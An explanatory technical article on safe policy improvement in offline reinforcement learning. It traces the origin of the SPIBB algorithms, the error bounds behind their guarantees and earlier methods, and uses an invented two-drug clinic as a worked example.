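# Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB: the original algorithms for safe policy improvement and their high-probability guarantee

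## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset without doing worse than the current one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from the rewards that follow those actions. In safe policy improvement, an organisation already has a policy in use and a record of what happened under it, and wants a better policy without much risk of getting a worse one. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a family of algorithms for this problem. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the first two, Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB.

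Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which is hard to justify where errors have serious consequences. Laroche and colleagues point out that in clinical tests and crop management, the outcome of a treatment may take several years to appear, so a bad policy could stay in effect for a long time. However, such fields often have records of past decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, name dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as applications where humans supervise data collection. Offline learning, also called batch learning, uses only existing records. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as training on a dataset that a behaviour policy collected once, without any interaction with the environment, and deploying the new policy only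 after training ends.

In medicine, people may know little about such a policy before it is used on a patient. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three had tested their policies in a prospective trial on people, and 45 relied on historical records alone. In the reviewers' own simulated insulin trial, every policy learned from records averaged over four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that generated the data, while evaluation on averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The cause was the averaging, which scrambled the order of measurements and doses, rather than a shortage of data. But safe policy improvement tries to rule out the same result, in which a policy looks better than current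 practice on paper and performs worse.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A finite MDP consists of finite sets of states 𝒳 and actions 𝒜, a transition probability P(x′|x,a) of moving to state x′ after action a in state x, a reward R(x,a), and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

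In an invented clinic, every patient starts in the state "ill", where the doctor chooses between a standard drug and an alternative. The standard drug cures 70% of patients and the alternative 40%. A cure brings a reward of 1 and ends the case. The remaining patients go to hospital, where the only treatment cures half of them, again for a reward of 1, and the case ends either way. Nobody at the clinic knows these percentages, which are part of the true MDP, written M*.

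Real problems have the same form but are much larger. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) builds an MDP of sepsis care from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients. Survival earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The MDP has 716 states, which group patients by their vital signs and other measurements, and 25 actions, which are combinations of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. This makes 17,900 state-action pairs, each with its own unknown transition probabilities.

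A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in state x. The policy that collected the data is the baseline policy, π_b. Suppose the clinic's doctors give the standard drug to 98% of patients and the alternative to 2%. It matters that this baseline is stochastic, meaning it leaves something to chance, because if the doctors always prescribed the standard drug, the data would contain no record of the alternative.

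The return of one case is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(x) of a policy π is the expected return when following π from state x. The action value Q(x,a) is the expected return when taking action a in state x and following π afterwards. V(x) is therefore the average of Q(x,a) over the actions, weighted by π(a|x). The performance of π in a model M, written ρ(π, M), is its value in the initial state.

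With γ = 0.9, the standard drug has an action value of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.835. The first term comes from patients cured immediately, and the second from those who recover in hospital one step later. The alternative drug has an action value of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.67. The baseline chooses the standard drug 98% of the time and the alternative 2% of the time, so its performance ρ(π_b, M*) is 0.98 × 0.835 + 0.02 × 0.67, or about 0.832.

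The discount factor also determines how far into the future rewards matter. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers often treat as a planning horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.95, the value Laroche and colleagues use in most of their experiments. Equivalently, if the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step, it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. If every reward is at most R_max in absolute value, every return is at most R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. This bound can be much larger than any possible return. In the clinic example it is 10, although no patient's return can exceed 1. The guarantees for SPIBB therefore use V_max, any known upper bound on the absolute value of the return, which may be much smaller than R_max/(1−γ).

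### The estimated model

An offline learner has no access to M*. It has a dataset D of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The simplest thing to do with D is to count. Let N_D(x,a) be the number of times action a occurs in state x, and N_D(x,a,x′) the number of those times on which x′ came next. The estimated transition probability is the observed frequency,

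P̂(x′|x,a) = N_D(x,a,x′) / N_D(x,a),

and the estimated reward is the mean of the observed rewards. Together they make up the estimated MDP, M̂. Statisticians call it the maximum-likelihood estimate, because no other choice of transition probabilities would make the observed transitions more probable. Where a pair never occurs the fraction has no value, and some convention has to fill the gap. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, for instance, treat the action as unavailable in that state.

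Once M̂ exists, finding the best policy in it is a routine computation. Laroche and colleagues call a learner that does only this Basic RL. Its weakness is that M̂ contains the observed frequencies but not the number of observations behind them. For example, two cures in two patients and two thousand cures in two thousand patients both give an estimated probability of 1.

Suppose the clinic's dataset covers 100 patients. Of the 98 who took the standard drug, 68 recovered at once and 30 went to hospital, where 15 recovered. Two patients took the alternative, and both happened to recover.

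| Drug | Patients in D | Cure rate in M* | Cure rate in M̂ | Action value in M* | Action value in M̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.835 | 0.83 |
| Alternative | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The estimate for the standard drug is close to the truth, but the estimate for the alternative is badly wrong. It is also the highest in its column, so Basic RL prescribes the alternative to everyone. This policy's expected performance in M̂ is a perfect 1, but its true performance is 0.67, below the 0.832 of the doctors' existing practice.

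This happens in about one dataset in six, since both patients recover on the alternative with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The risk grows with the number of rarely tried alternatives. If the clinic had ten, each with a true cure rate of 40% and each tried on two patients, then in about 83% of datasets at least one would cure both of its patients, and Basic RL would pick it.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the data; the others give a reward 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one bad action almost certainly gave a reward on its only trial, so its average is perfect, while the good action almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000. A learner that picks the action with the highest average therefore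 almost never picks the good one. The paper connects this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest noisy estimate to be overestimated. Underestimates do harm only if they hide all the good choices, whereas a single large overestimate is enough to attract the learner. The paper acknowledges that the example looks contrived, but argues that it fairly represents problems with many states, where the learner in effect chooses among whole policies. A grid with 25 states and four actions already has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, and no realistic dataset tests more than a tiny fraction of them.

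A larger dataset helps only if it contains more trials of the rare actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose mean rewards are 1 and 0. The data contain exactly one noisy trial of the worse option, however many there are of the better one, so choosing the option with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation at every sample size. The example is artificial, because under a fixed stochastic baseline the rare action would eventually accumulate trials. At the clinic, 10,000 patients would yield about 200 on the alternative drug. In an MDP with many states, though, accumulating enough trials of each state-action pair can take a very large dataset. Laroche and colleagues ran Basic RL on a grid with 25 states and four actions and found that it sometimes learned very poor policies even from very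 large datasets. They attributed this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that certain state-action pairs still had only one or two observations.

### What counts as safe improvement

The goal of safe policy improvement is a statement about the true MDP. A learning procedure should return a policy π such that

ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ.

ζ is the largest shortfall that the user will tolerate, in the same units as the return. With ζ = 0.05, the clinic's new policy must have a true performance of at least 0.782. With ζ = 0, it must perform at least as well as the current policy. Returns in the clinic lie between 0 and 1, so every policy would trivially satisfy the guarantee with ζ = 1.

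δ is how often the promise may fail. The randomness lies in which patients happened to end up in the records. If many clinics with the same true MDP each collected their own dataset and ran the same procedure, at most a fraction δ of them should end up with a policy below the tolerated level. δ puts no limit on how bad the policy is in those failures. (Laroche and colleagues start from a slightly different version, the percentile criterion, in which the dataset stays fixed and the uncertainty concerns which MDP produced it.)

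Basic RL at the clinic shows that ζ and δ are not interchangeable. If every dataset contains exactly two trials of the alternative drug, basic RL loses about 0.16 of return in about 16% of datasets and does slightly better than the doctors in the rest. It fails the test with ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, because the loss is larger than ζ and occurs more often than δ allows. Raising δ to 0.2 lets it pass, though patients at the clinics where it does worse are no better off. If ζ is raised to 0.17 instead, it passes for any δ, because the loss is now within the tolerated amount.

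Ignoring the data and returning the baseline meets the goal for every ζ ≥ 0 and every δ. The difficulty is to improve on the baseline while keeping the guarantee, which depends on knowing how far M̂ can be from M*. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average of n observations lies far from its true mean, so they give the number of observations needed to keep M̂ close enough to M* with high probability.

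The safety guarantee covers expected return, which is an average over everything that can happen, and does not ensure that the policy avoids particular harmful states. Suppose the alternative drug occasionally caused a lasting injury, and the reward function scored an injury as 0, the same as any other failed treatment. A new policy that cured three more patients in every hundred and injured one would count as an improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement over a baseline that the user assumes to be safe, but sets no limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. They add a shield, which uses a list of unsafe states to remove risky actions before the learner optimises. In their tests on Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes to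 avoid, the methods without the shield learned policies with unsafe actions when datasets were small.

SPIBB deals with the lucky-sample problem by using the number of times each state-action pair was observed. The user sets a threshold N∧, and pairs with fewer observations than that form the bootstrapped set. On those pairs the new policy falls back on the baseline; elsewhere it does whatever works best in M̂. With a threshold of 10, for example, the clinic's alternative drug keeps its 2% share despite the two lucky patients. The two original algorithms differ in how strictly they follow the baseline. Π_b-SPIBB gives each rarely observed action exactly its baseline probability, and Laroche and colleagues prove a theorem for this version that bounds, with probability at least 1−δ, how much worse the new policy can perform than the baseline. Π_≤b-SPIBB gives such an action at most its baseline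 probability, so it can also drop a rarely observed action whose few results look bad. It often did better in their experiments, but it has no such theorem.

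## Before 2017: guarantees that needed every action to be well observed

Safe policy improvement needs a way to judge a policy when nobody knows the true MDP. One answer from operations research is the percentile criterion, the requirement that a performance condition hold with probability at least 1 − δ under uncertainty about the environment. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied several such criteria for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities come from data. Laroche and colleagues write the criterion as a comparison with the baseline. They start from a posterior distribution over MDPs, which gives the plausibility of each possible environment M in light of the dataset D, and look for the policy π that maximises

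E[ρ(π, M)] subject to P(ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both the expectation and the probability run over M.

In the clinic, suppose that every cure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the data. After two recoveries in two patients, the expected cure rate of the alternative drug is 75%, against 69% for the standard drug. Switching everyone to the alternative therefore raises expected performance, but the chance that it loses more than ζ = 0.05 is roughly one in five, which exceeds the limit of δ = 0.1. The best policy that satisfies the constraint gives the alternative to about 40% of patients. Its true performance is 0.77, slightly under the tolerated 0.78, because the alternative's real cure rate of 40% is among the lowest 10% of possibilities, which the constraint does not cover.

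The clinic calculation involves three unknown cure rates, but the same calculation is usually impractical with thousands of unknown transition probabilities. Delage and Mannor found efficient solutions for some forms of uncertainty and described others as "highly intractable". *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) states that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Researchers therefore looked for conditions that are easier to check and still imply safety.

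### Testing a finished policy on the records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested policies without a model of the environment. The user chooses a performance level and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below that level with probability at most δ. If the level is the baseline's performance, this is a guarantee of safe improvement. The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on a candidate policy's performance and accepts the candidate only if the bound is high enough.

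The bound comes from importance sampling, which estimates how one policy would perform from cases recorded under another. It multiplies each recorded return by a weight, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the baseline. For a policy that gives every patient the alternative drug, the two patients who took it have weight 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 98 have weight 0. The estimated performance is (50 + 50)/100 = 1. If one more patient had taken the drug and recovered, the estimate would have been 1.5, which is more than any patient's return can be. Such estimates are right on average over many datasets but vary widely between them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value, gives a margin of about 6 here at 95% confidence. The lower bound is about −5, so the clinic keeps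 its current policy.

The clinic's patients face a single choice of drug, but in longer problems the weights multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of 20 recorded actions, that record gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo, Thomas and Brunskill that the data required by methods that use these weights grows exponentially with the horizon. They also say the approach has an advantage over SPIBB, because its guarantee does not depend on a model and so extends to problems with infinitely many states. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact bounds from importance sampling need a substantial amount of data to become tight, and instead uses approximate bounds that need less data but are not strict guarantees. When Laroche and colleagues ran the 2015 method on their 25-state grid, it was nearly safe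 but stayed well short of the optimal policy. It performed best with δ = 0.9, which nominally allows a worse policy nine times out of ten.

Another drawback is that the test accepts or rejects the whole policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue that this is too restrictive when some parts of the environment are much better understood than others. Suppose a hospital's candidate policy improves treatment in a ward with thousands of records and also changes treatment in a ward with ten. Uncertainty about the second ward can cause the test to reject the whole policy, including the improvement in the first. Petrik and colleagues wanted a method that uses the learned policy in states where the data are good and the baseline policy elsewhere, which required a measure of how reliable the estimated model is at each state-action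 pair.

### How far the estimated model can be from the true one

The usual measure is the L1 error of a transition estimate, the sum over next states of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. For the clinic's alternative drug, the true probability of cure is 0.4 but the estimate is 1, and the true probability of hospital is 0.6 but the estimate is 0, so the L1 error is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. For the standard drug it is about 0.01. The error is largest, at 2, when the true and estimated distributions have no outcome in common.

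A learner cannot compute this error, because it does not have the true probabilities, but it can bound it. The standard tool is an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in a 2003 Hewlett-Packard technical report. After n observations of a state-action pair,

P(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2^|𝒳| − 2) · exp(−nε²/2),

where |𝒳| is the number of states. The derivation is short, and it explains the odd-looking factor 2^|𝒳|.

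For any set E of next states, the observed frequency P̂(E) is an average of n zeros and ones, with a one for each time the next state fell in E. By Hoeffding's inequality, P̂(E) exceeds the true probability P(E) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).

Let E be the set of all states whose observed frequency exceeds their true probability. Since both distributions add up to 1, the total excess on E equals the total shortfall on the other states. The L1 error is the sum of the two, so it is twice the excess on E. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, state this fact as Scheffé's identity: the L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

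An L1 error of at least ε therefore means that some set E has an excess of at least ε/2. For a given set, Hoeffding's inequality with t = ε/2 bounds the probability of such an excess by exp(−nε²/2). The proof must cover every set that could have the excess. There are 2^|𝒳| − 2 of these, since the empty set and the full set never show a gap. By a union bound, the probability that at least one of them has such an excess is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, and so at most (2^|𝒳| − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

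The number of observations needed depends on the logarithm of the factor 2^|𝒳|, so it grows only linearly with |𝒳|. A cruder proof bounds each of the |𝒳| probabilities separately and adds up the errors. *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) finds that the cruder proof requires a number of samples roughly quadratic in the number of outcomes, while Weissman's requires a linear number. With 25 outcomes, an error of at most 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formulas give 8,635 samples for the cruder proof and 163 for Weissman's. Berend and Kontorovich prove a bound without the factor 2^|𝒳|, but the number of samples it requires also grows linearly and is 222 in this case. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) tightens Weissman's inequality for distributions with many outcomes.

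Counting every state as a possible outcome is also wasteful. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) point out in *More for Less* that |𝒳| stands in for the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and that the two are equal only if some action can lead to every state. States that cannot follow an action never appear after it in the data, so they add nothing to the error. If each move on a grid can end in at most four cells, and the user knows this in advance, 2⁴ = 16 could replace 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

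### The error function

Weissman's inequality covers one state-action pair, and a guarantee for the whole model has to cover all |𝒳||𝒜| of them. Petrik and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the pairs and solve for ε. They assume that the rewards are known. Laroche and colleagues also estimate the rewards, which adds a second possible failure for each pair and a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. The result is the error function

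e(x,a) = √( (2 / N_D(x,a)) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜|2^|𝒳| / δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every transition estimate has an L1 error of at most e(x,a), and every estimated reward is within e(x,a)·R_max of the truth. (The extra 2 is slightly generous. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a reward failure by 2·exp(−nε²/2), which exactly fills the gap left by the −2 in Weissman's factor. The cost is small, since log 2 is only 0.7.)

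The table gives e(x,a) for δ = 0.05 in three models: the clinic, with three states (ill, in hospital, case closed) and two actions; the grid of Laroche and colleagues, with 25 states and four actions; and the ICU-Sepsis model, with 716 states and 25 actions. The table caps values at 2, the largest possible L1 error.

| Observations of the pair | Clinic | Grid | ICU-Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
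| 10 | 1.23 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

An entry of 2 means that the bound excludes nothing. In the ICU-Sepsis model, a pair needs 255 observations before the bound excludes anything, which would come to more than 4.5 million observations across all 17,900 pairs. The number needed per pair is this high almost entirely because of the number of states. The factor 2^|𝒳| contributes 496 to the logarithm, while the 95% confidence level contributes 3.

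### Policies that are safe in every admissible MDP

Petrik and colleagues use the error function e(x,a) to define Ξ, the set of admissible MDPs that are still compatible with the data. An MDP belongs to Ξ if its transition probabilities lie within e(x,a) of the estimate at every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues add a matching condition on rewards. The true MDP belongs to Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ, so a policy that beats the baseline in every member of Ξ also beats it in M* with at least that probability.

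The percentile criterion uses a probability over environments, given a fixed dataset, so it requires a prior belief about environments. Using Weissman's inequality replaces this with a probability over datasets drawn from a fixed environment, which requires no prior.

Once Ξ is available, one approach is to choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over Ξ, and to adopt it only if that worst case is better than the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues prove that this is safe, but show that it can reject a better policy. In their example, the environment is well understood in one state and uncertain in the next. The optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state, and both policies then do the same thing in the uncertain state, which yields either 10 or −10. The optimal policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The test would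 reject even the baseline itself, because its worst case of −10 is below its best case of 10. It also rejects the optimal policy, because −9 is below 10, although that policy returns exactly 1 more than the baseline in both cases.

Without the test, the worst-case approach can produce bad policies. Laroche and colleagues report that the test always failed in their experiments, and that on their grid the policies it would have rejected did even worse than those of Basic RL. Agents following these policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the error bounds smallest, instead of heading for the goal.

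Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within the same environment. They choose the policy that solves

max over π of min over M ∈ Ξ of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)].

This is called minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline always scores 0, so the best score is never negative, and the solution is safe whenever M* is in Ξ. This holds for any dataset, however small. If the data justify no change, the baseline is itself a solution. The solution may need to be a randomised policy. In one example from the paper, there are two admissible environments. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, while another action gains nothing in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of one half.

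This formulation has desirable properties, but it is NP-hard to solve, even when the new policy is fixed and only the worst case has to be found. For a single policy, the least favourable transitions can be worked out state by state. When two policies are compared, a transition that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline, so the choice in one state depends on the choices in others. Petrik and colleagues show that this dependence is enough to encode Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

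The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's transitions are known exactly, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that sets the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue this is reasonable because the baseline usually collected the data, which should therefore contain many examples of its actions. They tested the approximation on a simulated customer-interaction problem with 36 states and on a battery-trading problem in which only the price movements were uncertain. On the customer-interaction problem, it reliably improved on the baseline even with few samples, while the optimal policy of the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline.

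However, their baseline is deterministic. Laroche and colleagues note that if the baseline gives every action some probability, as it does in their own work, the approximation sets every error to zero and amounts to Basic RL. The clinic's doctors prescribe the alternative drug to 2% of patients, so the method would treat the drug's cure rate of two out of two as exact. Laroche and colleagues add that the approximation keeps its guarantee only when combined with a conservative safety test. This test consistently failed in their experiments, and they left the method out of their comparisons.

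### Optimising the estimated model directly

Basic RL is cheap to compute, and it too has a guarantee if the model is accurate enough. Theorem 8 of Petrik and colleagues bounds how far the optimal policy of M̂, written π̂ here, can fall below the true optimum π*:

ρ(π*, M*) − ρ(π̂, M*) ≤ (2γR_max / (1−γ)²) · ‖e‖∞,

where ‖e‖∞ is the largest value of e(x,a) over all state-action pairs.

The first part of the proof compares the performance of a single policy in M* and in M̂. Consider one step. The two models give different probabilities to the next states, and no state is worth more than R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value, so the expected value of the next state differs by at most e(x,a) · R_max/(1−γ). The next state comes one step later, which brings in a factor of γ. An error of this size can occur at every step, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1−γ). The policy's performance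 in the two models therefore differs by at most

Δ = γR_max‖e‖∞ / (1−γ)².

The second part applies this twice:

ρ(π̂, M*) ≥ ρ(π̂, M̂) − Δ ≥ ρ(π*, M̂) − Δ ≥ ρ(π*, M*) − 2Δ.

Each outer inequality changes the model in which a policy is evaluated, which loosens the bound by Δ. The middle one holds because π̂ is the best policy in M̂, so it has at least as high a value there as π*.

The theorem concerns the distance from the best possible policy. Since the baseline is no better than the best policy, π̂ also falls at most 2Δ below the baseline, and it is a ζ-approximate safe improvement whenever 2Δ ≤ ζ. Laroche and colleagues turn this into a number of observations. They replace R_max/(1−γ) with V_max, the known bound on returns, and drop the remaining γ. (If V_max equals R_max/(1−γ), dropping the γ leaves exactly enough room for the error in the estimated rewards.) The condition becomes

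(2V_max / (1−γ)) · ‖e‖∞ ≤ ζ.

Inserting the formula for e, squaring and solving for the count gives

N_D(x,a) ≥ N∧ = (8V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)) · log(2|𝒳||𝒜|2^|𝒳| / δ) for every pair (x,a).

Halving the tolerated loss ζ quadruples the required count, and so does doubling the horizon 1/(1−γ) if V_max stays the same. The confidence level matters much less, since δ appears only inside the logarithm.

For the clinic, with V_max = 1, ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.4 million observations of each pair. If the hospital's recovery rate were known, Hoeffding's inequality alone shows that about 1,060 patients on each drug would be enough to choose between the two with the same tolerance and confidence. Much of the difference comes from the discount factor, because the general proof allows errors to build up over a horizon of ten steps, while the clinic's cases end after two at most.

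### One rarely tried action

Theorem 8 depends on the largest error anywhere in the model, so it needs a large count for every action, not only for the actions that matter. Suppose the standard drug has a million trials and the alternative has two. The error bound for the standard drug is about 0.004, but the alternative's is at its maximum of 2, and so is ‖e‖∞, however many more trials the standard drug gets. With γ = 0.9, the theorem then limits the loss to 360R_max. Returns lie between −10R_max and 10R_max, so no two policies can differ by more than 20R_max, and the theorem excludes nothing.

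Laroche and colleagues report that ‖e‖∞ would have been 2 in all their experiments. The rarely tried actions on their grid are enough to cause this, even in large datasets. According to Wienhöft and colleagues, users therefore need a large dataset that covers the entire model well. That includes states that neither the old nor the new policy would normally visit.

A sharper proof could not ignore the rare pairs, because they can mislead Basic RL, as the two lucky patients did at the clinic. The robust-regret method avoids this problem because a change that relies on a poorly known pair scores badly in some admissible MDP. Petrik and colleagues prove a tighter bound for this method. The bound counts errors only along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline, weighted by how often each policy visits the states, so a pair that neither policy uses has no effect. They prove the same bound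 for the worst-case approach with its acceptance test, although that approach's actual loss can be arbitrarily larger than the robust-regret method's.

Solving the robust-regret problem exactly is NP-hard, but known algorithms efficiently find the policy with the best worst-case performance. Using that policy only when it passes the acceptance test is safe for any dataset, as long as M* is in Ξ. However, this method returns the baseline unchanged whenever the test fails. Basic RL doesn't need the test, but its guarantee requires N∧ observations of every state-action pair, and how quickly the data can reach that number depends on the baseline. The clinic's doctors give the alternative drug to one patient in fifty, so 2.4 million trials of it would take about 120 million patients.

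## 2017 to 2019: the bootstrapped set and the Π_b-SPIBB algorithm

The guarantee for Basic RL requires N∧ observations of every state-action pair. In December 2017, Laroche and colleagues posted a preprint that removes this requirement for the rarely observed pairs, which form the bootstrapped set 𝔅. They proposed two algorithms with safety guarantees, one value-based and one policy-based, that differ in what they take from the baseline.

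The value-based algorithm, Q^π_b-SPIBB-1, averages the returns that followed each rarely observed action in the records. It then optimises a policy in a modified model, where taking such an action ends the episode and gives that average as an immediate reward. Because the baseline made all the later decisions in the records, the guarantee applies to a policy that returns to the baseline after taking such an action.

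This approach needs fewer observations of the bootstrapped pairs, because an expected return is a single number. Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound its error, and the factor 2^|𝒳| disappears. An early version of the preprint gives the required count for each bootstrapped pair as

(8V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)) · log(4|𝒳||𝒜| / δ).

For the ICU-Sepsis model with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 14, compared with 510 in the formula for N∧, so the requirement is 36 times smaller. It still applies to every bootstrapped pair, and for the clinic's alternative drug it comes to about 2 million patients. With the two patients in the records, the average return is 1, and the value-based algorithm prescribes the alternative to everyone, just as Basic RL does.

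The policy-based algorithm, Π_b-SPIBB, uses the baseline's probabilities instead of its results. It requires no minimum count for the bootstrapped pairs and no final acceptance test, but the user must know how often the baseline takes each bootstrapped action.

The early version of the preprint tested both algorithms on a 25-state grid, together with three variants that had no guarantee. Each setting had at least 25,000 runs. The two value-based variants were unsafe on small datasets, which Laroche and colleagues attributed to their need for at least a few trials of every state-action pair. The third variant, the policy-based Π_0-SPIBB, gives bootstrapped actions zero probability, so it abandons good actions that the baseline rarely takes. The experiment exposed this weakness by using a baseline that usually walked along the walls, although random slips made that route a poor one. At some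 dataset sizes, Π_0-SPIBB removed the rare moves away from the wall, and its performance dropped sharply.

The later versions concentrate on the policy-based approach. Laroche and colleagues' abstract for the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning mentions a single, policy-based algorithm. Their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019 drops the value-based algorithms and Π_0-SPIBB and develops only Π_b-SPIBB and its relaxed variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB. It adds experiments on randomly generated MDPs and a version for neural networks, which the early preprint had listed as future work.

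### Knowing what the data cover

Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as a "knows what it knows" algorithm. The term comes from the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), which lets a learner reply "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. Each time it does so, it receives an observation of the correct answer. Every prediction it does make must be accurate to within ε, except with probability δ over the whole run. The number of "I don't know" replies must be limited, so the learner cannot avoid mistakes by never answering.

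Their simplest example with random outcomes is a biased coin. The learner outputs "I don't know" until it has observed (1/(2ε²)) · log(2/δ) tosses, and then predicts the observed frequency of heads. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 tosses. The threshold N∧ is likewise a number of observations beyond which the learner treats an estimate as reliable.

Another example shows why it helps to separate known from unknown quantities. An agent repeatedly chooses among paths through a small network, where the cost of each step depends on three unknown weights. It starts with a path that costs 13. Ordinary regression can fit the observed costs perfectly with the wrong weights and predict a cost of 14 for a path that costs 12. The agent then stays on the first path and never discovers the error. A learner that checks which costs the data determine would find that the cost of one step on the cheaper path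 is still unknown. It can then assume that step costs nothing, try the path and learn the true cost.

Li and colleagues had this kind of exploration in mind. They cite Rmax, an algorithm that labels each transition probability in an MDP as known or unknown and encourages the agent to gather experience of the unknown ones. At the clinic, such an algorithm would prescribe the alternative drug to many more patients until it had a reliable estimate of the drug's cure rate.

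SPIBB makes the same division but cannot collect more data, so it leaves decisions in the unknown part to the baseline. Laroche and colleagues call this pessimism, in contrast to the "optimism in the face of uncertainty" of exploring algorithms. SPIBB also has no counterpart to the limit on "I don't know" replies. In the coin example, each such reply leads to another toss, but SPIBB's dataset is fixed, so if it is small enough, every pair stays unknown.

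### The constraint on the new policy

The ICML paper defines the bootstrapped set by a strict inequality:

𝔅 = {(x,a) : N_D(x,a) < N∧}.

A pair with exactly N∧ observations is therefore outside 𝔅. This agrees with *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), where N∧ is the minimum number of samples for a pair to count as well known. Later, both Wienhöft and colleagues and *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) say in words that the set contains pairs with fewer than N∧ samples, but write "at most N∧" in their formulas. For whole numbers, the formula version is the same as raising the threshold by one, so it makes little difference except at N∧ = 0, where the strict version leaves 𝔅 empty and the formula version includes the pairs that never occur in the data.

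Π_b is the set of all policies that copy the baseline's probabilities on 𝔅:

π(a|x) = π_b(a|x) for every (x,a) ∈ 𝔅.

Π_b-SPIBB searches Π_b for the policy with the highest performance in the estimated model M̂. Π_b contains the baseline, so the search always has at least one candidate, and the resulting policy performs at least as well as the baseline in M̂.

The constraint applies to individual actions, not whole states. Suppose the doctors in a hospital ward choose among three drugs, two with 300 records each and one with five. A rule for whole states would either use all three estimates or leave the ward's practice unchanged. Π_b-SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for the drug with five records and gives the rest to whichever of the other two has the better estimate. It can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed, because a single well-observed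 action would keep its baseline probability.

In the clinic, for example, the standard drug is the only well-observed choice at a threshold of 10. It keeps its 98%, so the new policy is the same as the baseline, which is safe but brings no improvement.

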